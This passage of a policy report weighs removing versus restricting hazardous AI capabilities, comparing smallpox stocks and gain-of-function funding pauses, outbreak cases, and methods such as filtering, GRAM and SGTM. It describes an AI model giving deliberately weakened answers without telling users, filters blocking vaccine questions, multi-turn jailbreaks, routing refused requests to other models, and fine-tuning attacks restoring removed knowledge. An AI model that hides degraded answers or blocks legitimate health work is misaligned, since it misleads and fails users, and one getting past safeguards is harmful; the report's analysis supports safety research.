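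The synthesis of horsepox therefore reduced both the benefit and the harm of destroying the smallpox stocks, and we can't settle the argument from it without estimating which fell further. Much depends on who could rebuild the smallpox virus. If only a few expert laboratories could, destroying the stocks would still keep the virus from most attackers, and defenders would be able to recreate it. Destruction would protect very little if many people could rebuild the virus.

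The legal limits on recreating smallpox are also tighter than the technical ones. WHO's recommendations prohibit attempts to produce live smallpox virus from DNA. Since July 2026, American policy has also barred federal funding for research that recreates an eradicated or extinct agent. A government that destroyed its stocks and was counting on synthesis would first have to change these rules, possibly during an outbreak. It would make more sense to agree on an emergency exception before destroying the stocks.

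### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

The forgotten smallpox vials were among several accidents and oversights at American government laboratories in 2014. These incidents added to an existing dispute about gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily, to learn how dangerous it could become. On October 17, 2014, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause the severe diseases SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It asked researchers with existing grants to stop such experiments voluntarily. Researchers could still test natural viruses unless the tests were likely to have the same effect.

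The pause affected 21 projects, and 10 later received exemptions. The head of the funding agency could grant an exemption only after finding that the research was urgently necessary for public health or national security.

Coronavirus researchers made some of the strongest complaints. Ordinary mice don't catch MERS, so scientists were adapting the virus to mice in order to test vaccines and drugs. This counted as giving the virus a new property, even though the aim was to protect people. Influenza researchers had similar worries about developing vaccine strains. Within about two months, officials allowed several projects to resume, including work on MERS in mice.

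Nearly half the projects won exemptions, which suggests that the original pause covered a lot of protective work. It might also mean that agencies were generous towards research they had already chosen to fund. Nobody has measured how much the pause delayed any vaccine or drug. Critics of the experiments, including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thought that the most dangerous ones had contributed almost nothing to pandemic preparedness, so little would have been lost by stopping them.

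The government ended the pause on December 19, 2017, after more than three years, and replaced it with a review of each proposal that might create a more dangerous pandemic virus. An advisory board had concluded in 2016 that only a small part of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight.

### The 2025 order

On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to end federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that research institutions had been preparing for a different policy, due to take effect the next day. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace that policy. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed without a new policy and that there were signs the government was still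 funding risky virology.

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 20, 2026), bans funding for seven kinds of experiment if they could have serious consequences for society, including those that increase transmissibility, weaken a vaccine's effect or change which species a pathogen can infect. Cobb (2026) points out in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules used a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new ones are based on the possible consequences of the research. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their guidance. Projects suspended under the order remain suspended until the guidance and a new review body are in place.

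About half of the 40 such projects concern tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. It is odd for tuberculosis to dominate a list of pandemic dangers, because it spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the other stopped work involved antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, said in the article that the policy could be too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called it an attempt to frighten people away from all infectious disease research.

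The penalties could discourage useful research even if nobody intended it. A scientist who fails to recognise and report a banned experiment can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, but there is no penalty for abandoning a useful one. Developers that filter AI training data have a similar reason to remove too much if the public will blame them for a weapon their model helped build but never learn that the filtering delayed a vaccine.

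The new review body should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. In a declared emergency, officials can ask for an answer within 30 days if the expected benefits exceed the risks. A vaccine team that had to choose a design within three weeks might get its answer too late. The policy also has no clear equivalent of the 2014 exemption for research that meets the definition of dangerous, such as some experiments to adapt a virus to mice.

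Computer models face much lighter restrictions. Researchers may use federal money to develop biological AI models, and even to design new forms of a pathogen on a computer, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The limits apply when someone proposes to make the design in a laboratory. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that officials will monitor AI developments but not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects. The order covers only federally funded research, so a private company can decide for itself what to do with its models.

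### Where the comparison with AI holds

| | Smallpox stocks | Paused virus research | AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the decision removes | The last known live samples | Money for certain experiments | Knowledge in a model |
| What remains | Vaccines, related viruses and the genetic sequence | Samples, notes and, for a while, staff | Published papers, training methods and other models |
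| How it can return | Scientists rebuild the virus, if the rules allow it | Funding resumes | A developer or attacker trains the model again |
| How outsiders can check | They inspect two sites | They review grants | They have to search for digital copies |

The history of smallpox supports one part of the argument from quasi-option value, since governments did learn something useful while they waited. They found that developing vaccines depended less on live virus than developing drugs did, and that work on one disease could help with another. But they still did not decide whether to destroy the stocks, because countries never agreed on what evidence would be enough, and almost any new drug can be a reason to develop a better one.

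A developer that keeps a dangerous capability could easily repeat this mistake unless it sets a condition for removal that someone can check. For example, it might promise to remove the capability once specialist programs have matched the full version on a fixed set of vaccine tasks for a year. Someone other than the developer should judge the result, since the two countries that hold smallpox virus have been among the strongest supporters of keeping it.

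The research on tecovirimat and vaccines also shows how easily people can credit a dangerous virus with benefits that came from safer ones. Much of that research used vaccinia and other related viruses. Before keeping a full version of an AI model, a developer should check whether a version with general virology, but without the most hazardous material, would serve the vaccine laboratory just as well.

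The good safety record of the smallpox repositories doesn't show that a dangerous AI model can be stored as safely. The virus is kept in two buildings, which are easy to inspect, at least when politics permits. A thief who took a vial would also need a specialised laboratory to keep the virus alive and grow more of it. Someone who copies an AI model leaves the original untouched, so an inventory check would find nothing missing, and further copies cost almost nothing. An AI developer therefore needs stronger protection against theft than the repositories have, or a stronger reason to keep the capability.

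Forgotten copies are a problem in both cases, but probably a worse one for AI. A developer may have dozens of saved versions from different stages of training, as well as backups and copies on rented servers. If it announces that it has removed a capability but overlooks one of these, the vaccine laboratory loses the use of that capability while a thief who finds the copy can still use it.

Horsepox is the closest parallel. Since 2016, smallpox could be recreated by defenders and attackers alike, and the same has always been true of most AI capabilities. The Canadian team spent $100,000 recreating horsepox, far more than the $100 or less that Maiwald and colleagues estimated for reversing a filter, although neither figure covers everything an attacker would need. Removal can still be worthwhile if it slows attackers more than defenders.

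The funding pause is a better guide to what is lost under a limit that officials can lift. Some projects resumed within months because the scientists still had their viruses and knew how to use them. If the government had made them destroy everything, an exemption would only have let them start a long reconstruction. An AI developer that isn't sure which work a restriction will catch therefore has reason to begin with a permission limit. But the suspended tuberculosis projects show that such a limit can also last if nobody has to decide on exemptions by a fixed date.

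Frozen smallpox virus stays much the same for decades, but an AI model that led its field two years ago may now be of little use to a vaccine laboratory. A developer that wants to keep a capability available therefore has to build it into each new generation of models and protect it again, which is more expensive than keeping a vial. The developer also has to decide with every generation whether to keep the capability, whereas governments could leave the smallpox virus in the freezer by failing to agree on whether to destroy it.

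## Testing the decision against outbreaks and unforeseen needs

In 2026, Claude's restrictions blocked CDC staff who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* and Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots* both summarise. People usually catch hantavirus by breathing in particles from rodent droppings. How much harm the block did depends on what else was slowing the response.

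### The hantavirus outbreak

The cruise ship MV Hondius left Argentina on April 1. Early that month, a 70-year-old Dutch passenger developed a fever and died less than a week later. His wife and a German woman also died. Nobody identified hantavirus in any patient until May 2, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The CDC is not even a player* (2026). It was the Andes strain, which can pass from person to person. By mid-May, there were at least 11 confirmed or suspected cases, including the three deaths, according to PhillyVoice's *CDC boosts staff monitoring hantavirus but says public health risk remains low* (2026).

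Neither summary of the Journal's investigation gives the questions that the CDC staff asked, the Claude model they used or how long the block lasted. If they were working on the Hondius outbreak, the block lasted at most about eight weeks, because nobody knew that it was hantavirus before May 2 and the outbreak ended in the last full week of June (Jetelina, 2026, *The irony of the hantavirus quarantine*). It may have lasted only an afternoon. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how many requests it blocked and how soon the staff got an answer, without revealing what they asked.

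Ordinary users had similar trouble around May 9. In the Hacker News post *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, the user pell described asking Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. A safety filter paused the chat and offered to continue it with Sonnet 4, an older model. In a new session, Opus answered questions about the virus itself, but the filter paused the chat again when pell asked about a vaccine. Another user got the same result after naming the Andes virus. A third had asked Sonnet 4.6 to predict the spread of hantavirus in the United States. One participant defended the filter by arguing that nobody can tell an amateur disease researcher from a home-grown bioterrorist without an interview.

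These are anecdotes, and none comes from the CDC, but they make the Journal's report more believable. They also show a filter allowing general questions about a virus while blocking one about protecting people from it.

Even so, the block probably made little difference to the outcome. The longest delay came before May 2, while passengers were falling ill and nobody knew why. A chatbot might have helped then, because a doctor could have described the symptoms and the port of departure and asked what to test for. But answering would have required only ordinary medical knowledge, which a developer has no reason to remove. Someone would also still have had to get a sample to a laboratory.

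After May 2, the American response was slow for reasons unrelated to AI. The CDC sent its first alert to doctors late on May 8. Mediafax's *Administrația Trump a restricționat accesul cercetătorilor la discuțiile despre Hantavirus și Ebola*, a Romanian report citing CNN, describes an order barring scientists at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases from talking directly to WHO about the outbreaks. The government later let some officials join WHO's online meetings, but only in small groups and only to listen. The CDC's hantavirus team started with three people and had about 100 by mid-May. There was also too little data to say anything definite, the virologist Kartik Chandran told the New York Times, and a model can't supply measurements that nobody has made.

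Jetelina credits the containment of the outbreak to WHO's leadership, specialists who knew the virus, the isolation teams in Omaha and the health departments that checked on people every day. Their work was enough because the Andes strain spreads poorly. Hantavirus kills 20% to 40% of the people it infects, and if it had spread like influenza, watching a few dozen passengers for 42 days would not have stopped it. The vaccine question that the filter blocked would then have been urgent. A developer can't judge from one small outbreak how much harm the same block would do in a large one.

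### What else the restrictions stopped

In the same month, Anthropic's restrictions stopped a request that the company had good reason to refuse. A user affiliated with a military research institute had proposed modifying the chikungunya virus, and *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) dates the proposal to May. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic later discovered the researchers were using an outside platform that automatically sent rejected requests to another AI model. The refusal may therefore have set them back only by the difference in quality between Claude and the next model.

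Staff at a public health agency are less likely to have such a platform, because they can usually use only the tools their employer has approved. A permission limit can therefore hinder honest users more than it hinders people willing to get around it.

Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini without using a second model. They steered the conversation gradually towards the forbidden subject and succeeded within five turns. They tested 15 models, and their success rate ranged from 8% to 88%, according to The Next Web. These results strengthen the case for removal.

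OpenAI executives were reluctant to have ChatGPT refuse many biology questions because public health workers and drug researchers rely on it, Digital Trends reports. But after OpenAI upgraded the model in the summer of 2025, hundreds of users began asking about poisons and biological weapons. Experts who read some of the conversations judged some of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the accounts, but those users already had the answers.

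### Ebola without a licensed vaccine

While American officials were dealing with hantavirus, an Ebola outbreak was growing in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. This outbreak is a better test than hantavirus of what a capability is worth, because the response lacked a vaccine. Several related viruses cause Ebola disease. The licensed vaccine Ervebo protects against the Zaire virus, which caused the largest epidemics, but Bundibugyo virus caused this outbreak, and no regulator had licensed a vaccine against it. That makes the outbreak an especially clear example for anyone who wants to keep a full version of a model in reserve.

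However, the history of Ervebo suggests that design was not the main obstacle. The vaccine is a livestock virus that carries the surface protein of the Zaire virus. Scientists showed in 2005 that it protected monkeys, but it went largely unused for lack of a market until the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016, which killed more than 11,000 people. A trial in Guinea in 2015 showed that it worked in people, and regulators approved it in 2019. By 2013, researchers had also protected monkeys from Bundibugyo virus with vaccines of the same type. The basic design was therefore at least 13 years old when the 2026 outbreak began. Using it required money for human trials and a stock of doses, not a new discovery by an AI model.

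Two outbreaks in Uganda show how much a stock of doses can matter. Both were of Sudan virus, another relative with no licensed vaccine. In 2022, the first trial doses arrived 79 days after officials declared the outbreak. By then the last patient had left hospital, so researchers couldn't find out whether the vaccine worked. In 2025, a trial began four days after the declaration, because doses were already in the country and researchers had planned the trial in advance. This preparation saved about 11 weeks, far more than a better model could have saved by speeding up vaccine design.

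A working vaccine isn't always enough either. Health workers had Ervebo from the first weeks of the Ebola outbreak that began in eastern Congo in 2018, and they vaccinated more than 300,000 people. The outbreak still lasted almost two years and killed more than 2,200 people, in part because armed groups attacked clinics and many residents distrusted the response.

The next table gives a rough judgement of which delays in a vaccine response AI could shorten, and whether that help would use knowledge a developer might remove.

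| Source of delay | Could a capable model shorten it? | Does that take hazardous knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting a vaccine design to the virus | Yes, by days or weeks | Sometimes |
| Designing a diagnostic test | Yes | Rarely |
| Writing trial plans and regulatory documents | Yes | No, although a filter may react to the virus's name |
| Producing doses | A little, by solving problems in growing the vaccine | Sometimes |
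| Waiting to see who falls ill in a trial | No | No |
| Reaching patients in a conflict zone | Hardly | No |
| Finding the money | No | No |

Much of the useful help is ordinary work that a model without advanced virology could still do. A filter that blocks anything mentioning Ebola would hinder the trial paperwork more than removing only advanced virology would.

The table also suggests that a model with advanced virology is most useful between outbreaks, when a laboratory has years to improve a design and test it in animals. Waiting several months to restore the capability would be tolerable then. But nobody pays to restore a capability in those years, for the same reason that nobody paid for large trials of Ervebo before 2014. A developer that removes virology and plans to restore it in an emergency may therefore lose most of the benefit before the emergency starts.

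### How Anthropic narrowed a biology block

Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it released Fable 5 in June 2026. Its tests had shown that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities not available elsewhere. Anthropic did not yet have a classifier that could separate harmless questions from dangerous ones well enough. It could have delayed the release for weeks or months while it built one, but it chose to let everyone else use the model while biologists waited.

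When the classifier sends a question to a weaker model, the user sees a notice. Fortune (2026) contrasts this with a restriction on AI development in the same release, under which Fable gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user. The notice is valuable in an emergency because it lets a vaccine researcher know to check the weaker model's work or ask a colleague, when they might otherwise build on a weakened answer.

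A written set of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, defines what the classifier should catch. At launch, the rules included a wide safety margin, so the classifier also caught questions that were almost certainly harmless. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe permitted uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then used the rules to produce new training examples, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use research questions.

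The update came out on August 7. In Anthropic's tests, it cut the number of biology questions that went to the weaker model by about 85%. Patients who wanted help with laboratory results benefited, as did students and doctors, but the vaccine researcher did not, because questions about virology and molecular design, the work closest to the danger, still went to the weaker model.

The whole process took about two months, longer than the 12 days in which the hypothetical prepared developer could retrain a filtered model, though that figure was invented. Anthropic could have switched the classifier off in minutes, but it took time to find a boundary that let harmless questions through and blocked the rest. During an outbreak, a health agency would need selective access almost immediately, and the only quick way to provide it is to lift the block for a named team and keep it in place for everyone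 else.

Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* called Anthropic's approach to biology a mixture of "ungrounded rhetoric, poor execution, and fear-mongering". The August update shows that the complaint about execution had some basis, because Anthropic found that it could allow most of the blocked questions.

But biologists were no worse off in June than in May, since they still had the models they had used before. In early July, Anthropic launched Claude Science, a set of research tools that runs on existing models such as Opus 4.8 and needs no special permission, according to HLTH's *Anthropic Launches Claude Science and Restores Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026). Biologists lost the difference in capability between Fable 5 and the model that answered instead, which a developer can measure by giving both models the same research tasks.

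An earlier and much broader limit had nothing to do with biology. In early March, the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the CDC, cut off its staff's access to Claude after President Trump declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude* quotes a Food and Drug Administration employee who feared the decision would wipe out 18 months of work. A federal judge blocked the designation, and by about April 6 staff were learning they could log in again, according to Swift's *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction* (2026). TechRadar's *Orwellian Notion* reports that they also got their old conversations and data back.

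That was less than four weeks before doctors identified hantavirus on the Hondius. If the court had ruled a month later, the CDC would have had no access to Claude in the first days of the outbreak. A limit that leaves the capability intact has the advantage of being reversible, and in this case one court order was enough to restore access. But a developer that keeps a capability for emergencies can't guarantee that a government agency will be allowed to use it.

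### When defenders came to want a hazardous skill

Needs can also arise outside biology. A model that finds flaws in software helps companies repair them, but also helps criminals break in. Anthropic thought its Mythos model was good enough at this to be dangerous. In early April 2026, under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected companies so that they could secure critical software before attackers had anything similar (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*).

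A government directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until about the start of July. By the middle of June, nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter defending access to such models and asking the administration to reverse its decision. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who organised the letter, told Axios (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026) that the government had set a precedent against defensive security research with American models. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* found that many companies were ready to use the models to look for vulnerabilities.

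In June, prominent defenders said they needed a skill that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. If Anthropic had removed the skill instead of restricting it, Project Glasswing would not have existed. Removing only that skill would also have been difficult, because a model needs much of the same knowledge to write secure code as to find mistakes in it.

But the case for removal is stronger than the letter suggests. Defenders want these models partly because attackers may soon have them, so defenders would have needed them less if every leading developer had removed the skill. The letter also gives no measurements to support its prediction of weaker defences. And misuse was a real worry, since Amazon researchers had got around the safeguards of Mythos 5, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Washington Examiner.

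The case for keeping the skill is also stronger in software than in biology. A company that finds a flaw first can often repair it within days, and an attacker who finds it later gains nothing from the repaired systems. A laboratory that finds a dangerous mutation first still has to make a vaccine, test it and persuade people to take it, so a short head start helps much less. The demand for Mythos among security experts is therefore weak evidence that vaccine laboratories would gain as much from a similar programme.

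The need was partly foreseen, because security experts had been searching for software flaws for decades, but models had become better at finding them. A developer that examines a capability when models are still poor at it will see little legitimate demand for it and may wrongly conclude that removing it would do no harm.

### Rehearsing emergencies before they happen

A developer can learn more from a rehearsal than from arguing about past cases. In a rehearsal, the developer gives teams of specialists an imagined emergency and asks them to work through the response. One team uses the public version of the model, another uses the full version, and a third works without AI. If the developer is considering removal, a fourth team uses a filtered version. Each team records how long every step takes and what it has to wait for.

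The waiting matters because a faster step doesn't always bring the result forward. Suppose a team needs 12 days to design a vaccine with the public version and 5 with the full one. Producing the first trial doses then takes another 60 days. Approval for the trial takes 75 days but can start at once. In this invented example, the trial begins on the following day:

| Time needed for approval | Public version | Full version, available at once | Full version, restored after 12 days |
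|---|---|---|---|
| 75 days | Day 75 | Day 75 | Day 77 |
| 10 days | Day 72 | Day 65 | Day 77 |

The full version saves a week if approval is fast but nothing if approval is slow, because the doses would sit in a freezer until the paperwork was finished. A capability therefore becomes more valuable as governments get better at the rest of the response, and a rehearsal that copies today's slow procedures will make it look less useful than it could be.

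A full version that takes 12 days to restore doesn't save time in either case, since the team can finish the design with the public version before then. Waiting would be worthwhile only if the public version couldn't produce a good design, so the teams should record the quality of each design as well as the time it took.

Some of the emergencies should resemble past ones. Anthropic could start by replaying the questions that CDC staff asked about hantavirus. Others should be unlike any past case.

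| Imagined emergency | What it would test |
|---|---|
| A new influenza strain with well-studied relatives | Whether specialist programs already do the job |
| A deadly virus from an unfamiliar family | Whether general knowledge of virology makes up for missing data |
| An unknown poison in a common food | Whether limits on toxicology slow down treatment |
| A fungus that destroys a staple crop | Whether rules written for human diseases get in the way |
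| An attack with an engineered pathogen | Whether a model without hazardous knowledge can recognise what it is dealing with |
| An outbreak during a dispute between the developer and the government | Whether anyone can reach the full version |

The people who choose what to remove should not write these scenarios, because they will tend to imagine needs that their plan already meets. A developer could instead show doctors, plant scientists, engineers and emergency planners the list of capabilities it plans to remove, and ask what they might one day want those capabilities for. Few people outside medicine would have guessed that snake venom would lead to a drug for high blood pressure.

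The rehearsal also needs a separate team to play the attackers, because otherwise it would measure only the benefits of keeping the capability. Working under strict security and stopping short of anything usable, this team should try to get help with a harmful plan from each version of the model. If the full version saves a vaccine laboratory one week but saves the attackers a year, the developer has a strong argument for removal.

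The results show which kinds of emergency would make the capability decisive, but not how likely those emergencies are. If not having the full version was the main cause of delay in three of ten scenarios, that doesn't mean there is a 30% chance of needing it, because somebody chose the scenarios. A developer can ask epidemiologists how likely each kind of emergency is. The developer should repeat the exercise with each new generation of models, because the model that answers when the best one is blocked will also have improved.

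## Choosing a technical way to keep a full version

In the invented rehearsal, restoring the full version took 12 days, which was too long to save any time. A developer can do better by preparing the right kind of reserve. It can keep only the data from which a model could relearn the capability, or it can keep an unfiltered checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model trained on all the data. It can also fine-tune a separate branch of the public model on virology, build one model with a part that it removes before release, or leave the capability in the public model and block its use.

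| Form of reserve | What the public version contains | What restoration requires | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled data | Only what the filter missed | Training a model on the data and testing it | Material for retraining any open-weight model |
| Unfiltered checkpoint | Only what the filter missed, or suppressed knowledge if the developer used unlearning | Loading the saved copy | The whole capability, ready to use |
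| Separate branch | Only what the filter missed | Loading the branch | The whole capability, ready to use |
| Detachable part | Whatever spread from the part into the rest of the model | Reattaching the part | The whole capability, but only with both the part and the rest |
| Permission limit | Everything | Changing a setting | The whole capability, from the servers that answer the public |

The last column assumes the thief reaches the reserve. A developer can keep the first four options on isolated machines that few people use, while a model behind a permission limit has to run wherever customers need it.

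### Keeping the data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to control biological data. It sorts the data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what a model could learn from it.

| Level | Data | Main condition for access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Logged and rate-limited use |
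| 2 | Measurements of how viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outdoors or escape detection | Proof of identity |
| 3 | Measurements of how human viruses spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist drugs | Approval of the particular use |
| 4 | Measurements of variants with enhanced abilities, from families that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

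A vaccine researcher who wants to know which mutations defeat antibodies would need data from level 3 or 4. Scientists would use that data in a trusted research environment, a secure facility where they bring their programs to the data and take out only results that have passed a check. Researchers already study health records this way, for example through OpenSAFELY in England. Models trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay inside, so a laboratory could use a full version without holding a copy. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that existing facilities have not handled large training runs and might need special computing clusters.

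The proposal's main weakness is that it covers only newly created data. Published papers and genomes would stay public, so an attacker could still use them to retrain a filtered model. The levels would become more useful as laboratories produce new measurements, which are expensive and require expertise, but only if dangerous models need such measurements. Some models already predict how well a virus will do from its genetic sequence alone, and Bloomfield and colleagues say they would have to revise the levels if models could learn enough from sequences.

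They would also lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a major outbreak. Vaccine laboratories everywhere could then start work without applying for access, but attackers could use the data too. With the other reserves, a developer can limit access to one team.

### Keeping a second model or a branch

A developer can keep a full version by training two models, one on all the data and one on filtered data. Neither would depend on an experimental method, but the second training run would cost about as much as the first. Unlearning would avoid the second run, since the developer could make the public version from the full one, but its protection is easy to undo.

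Branching from the public model takes much less compute. The developer trains the public model on filtered data, copies it, and fine-tunes the copy on virology, mixing in ordinary text so that the copy keeps its other abilities. The developer can instead leave the public model unchanged and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters that modifies the model's calculations. The full version is then the public model with the adapter added.

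It is unclear how good the branch would be. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites research suggesting that a model may learn less from material added in fine-tuning than from material mixed into pretraining. A vaccine laboratory might therefore get a full version that knows the facts of virology but reasons about them less well than a model that learned virology from the start.

### How GRAM works

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues published GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), a method that includes virology in pretraining but keeps much of what the model learns from it in a removable part.

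A language model processes text in a stack of layers. GRAM keeps a nearly ordinary network as its core and adds a module for each hazardous domain, made up of a few extra units in each layer. In the main experiment, each module was a tenth as wide as the part of the core it sat beside.

The model learns from text in batches. Each batch has a subject label that determines what parts of the network the model uses and what parts the training algorithm then adjusts.

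| Batch | Parts the model uses | Parts the algorithm adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core, plus one randomly chosen module a fifth of the time | Every part in use |
| Virology | The core and the virology module | The virology module every time, and the core half the time |
| Another hazardous domain | The core and that domain's module | That module every time, and the core half the time |

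Adding a random module to some general batches trains the core to work well whether modules are on or off. After training, the developer either deletes a module or switches it off by setting its output to zero. The rest of the model needs no further training.

Roland and colleagues measure the result with a compute ratio:

Compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to match the tested model ÷ the ordinary model's full training

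The ordinary model is the same size and learns from all the data. Suppose it trains for 10,000 steps. If a GRAM model with virology switched off predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did after 6,000 steps, its compute ratio on virology is 0.6. A ratio of 1 means that nothing was lost.

Removal can succeed even if the ratio stays well above zero, because a model that knows English can predict much of a virology paper without knowing any virology. The useful comparison is therefore with a filtered model. In a small test on children's stories, a filtered model that had never seen stories about deadlines still had a ratio of 0.65 on them, and GRAM with the deadline module off had 0.61.

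The same test illustrates what removal looks like. The researchers asked the model to finish a story in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home. The boy met a small glowing alien when the module for alien stories was on, and saw tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

### Testing GRAM on virology

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four special domains. The four domains were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code.

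With only the virology module on, GRAM had a compute ratio of about 0.98 on virology. With a module off, it did about as badly on that module's domain as a filtered model. General performance stayed close to the ordinary model's either way.

A LoRA adapter on a filtered model did nearly as well on virology, with a ratio of about 0.95. GRAM also had an advantage in this comparison, because it saw virology text about three times as often as the ordinary model did. Roland and colleagues now think a change to their training software would make the extra exposure unnecessary. GRAM was better at combining domains. Its virology performance held steady when all four modules were on, while adapters generally interfered with one another.

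The developer can also turn a module partly on, and performance in its domain rises smoothly with the setting. This has limited use for safety, because nothing in the experiment suggests that a half-strength virology module keeps the knowledge needed for vaccines but not the knowledge needed for weapons.

The researchers compared five profiles: a model with only general knowledge, and four models that each added one special domain. Filtering needs five training runs to produce them and GRAM needs one, so GRAM cuts the training cost to a fifth. That one run could also give a developer all 16 combinations of the four modules. But a developer that wants only a public version and a virology version would need two runs with filtering, so GRAM would halve its training cost. Adapters offer the same saving.

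Roland and colleagues also trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As GRAM models got larger, they fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed domains but kept their general performance. Filtered models showed the same pattern. This is encouraging, although the two largest sizes had only one training run each. Roland and colleagues also point out that larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A very large public version might therefore perform better on virology than a small model trained on it.

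The evidence on resistance to attackers is weaker. In the 800-million-parameter test, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about 500,000 tokens from each removed domain, for up to 200 passes. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did, while an unlearned model recovered most of what it had lost. But *Deep Ignorance* attacked its filtered models with 305 million tokens of biology papers, about 600 times as much text. Roland and colleagues describe their attacker as limited and expect more data to restore part of the capability.

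The attack also became easier to resist as the models grew, because it always used 500,000 tokens. That was about a fifth of the training text on each special domain for the smallest model, but only about 0.2% for the largest. An attacker retraining a larger model would probably collect more text, so some of the improvement may come from the design of the test.

### What the developer detaches

With GRAM, a developer can serve the public and a virology team from the same machines by switching the module on for each authorised request. This is convenient but gives up much of the protection against theft, because a thief who copied the model from those machines would also get the module, as with a permission limit. To avoid this, the developer has to delete the module from every public server and run the full version elsewhere.

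Developers of open-weight models have to delete the module anyway, because anyone who downloads the model could switch it on. AE Studio, which carried out the research with Anthropic, reports in its newsletter *GRAM momentum edition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named GRAM as a promising way to make such releases safer. After an open-weight release, however, the module is the only part still secret, and it is small. In the 800-million-parameter model it had 49 million parameters, which would fit in a file of about 100 megabytes. The developer would have to guard that file as carefully as a complete model.

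As with filtering, people can still put the missing knowledge in a prompt. In an online discussion of the work by Roland and colleagues, one participant pointed out that the developer of a closed model could notice someone feeding it a huge amount of virology and step in, while the developer of an open-weight model could not.

### When the labels are wrong

In GRAM's main experiment, every batch had the right label. A developer working with trillions of tokens can't expect that, because its classifiers will miss some hazardous passages and many others will appear in otherwise harmless documents.

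Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which *Beyond Data Filtering* introduced in December 2025, deals with this problem. It reserves a few of the model's existing units for the hazardous subject instead of adding modules. Text that a classifier marks as hazardous can change only those units. The model processes some of the clearly harmless text with the reserved units switched off, so it learns to work without them. All other text, including any hazardous passages the classifier missed, can change the whole model. After training, the developer sets the reserved units to zero.

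Once the reserved units have begun to specialise, they respond most strongly to hazardous text, and the training algorithm makes its largest relative changes there even when the labelling missed a passage. This limits how far hazardous knowledge spreads through the rest of the model. The researchers tested this on small models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. A filter that missed the same passages would have let the model learn from all of them.

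The leak shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But dangerous virology is much harder to tell from useful virology than Spanish is from English, so the leak could be larger in practice.

GRAM has a similar advantage. Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from the training data of a 400-million-parameter model and let every module learn from the unlabelled text. With the modules off, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters, which had to treat unlabelled text as harmless. A developer with unreliable labels therefore has more reason to choose GRAM or SGTM over a simple branch.

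In a more realistic test of SGTM, researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Retraining it to an ordinary model's level in biology took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for a model whose training data had been strictly filtered to remove biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science. A model that had gone through unlearning needed only 13 million.

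Removing biology with SGTM also reduced what the model knew about those neighbouring fields, where it performed like an ordinary model trained with 38% less computing. The equivalent reduction in computing was 67% with the strict filter and 7% with a filter that removed only biology articles. On general knowledge, the reduction with SGTM was about 5%.

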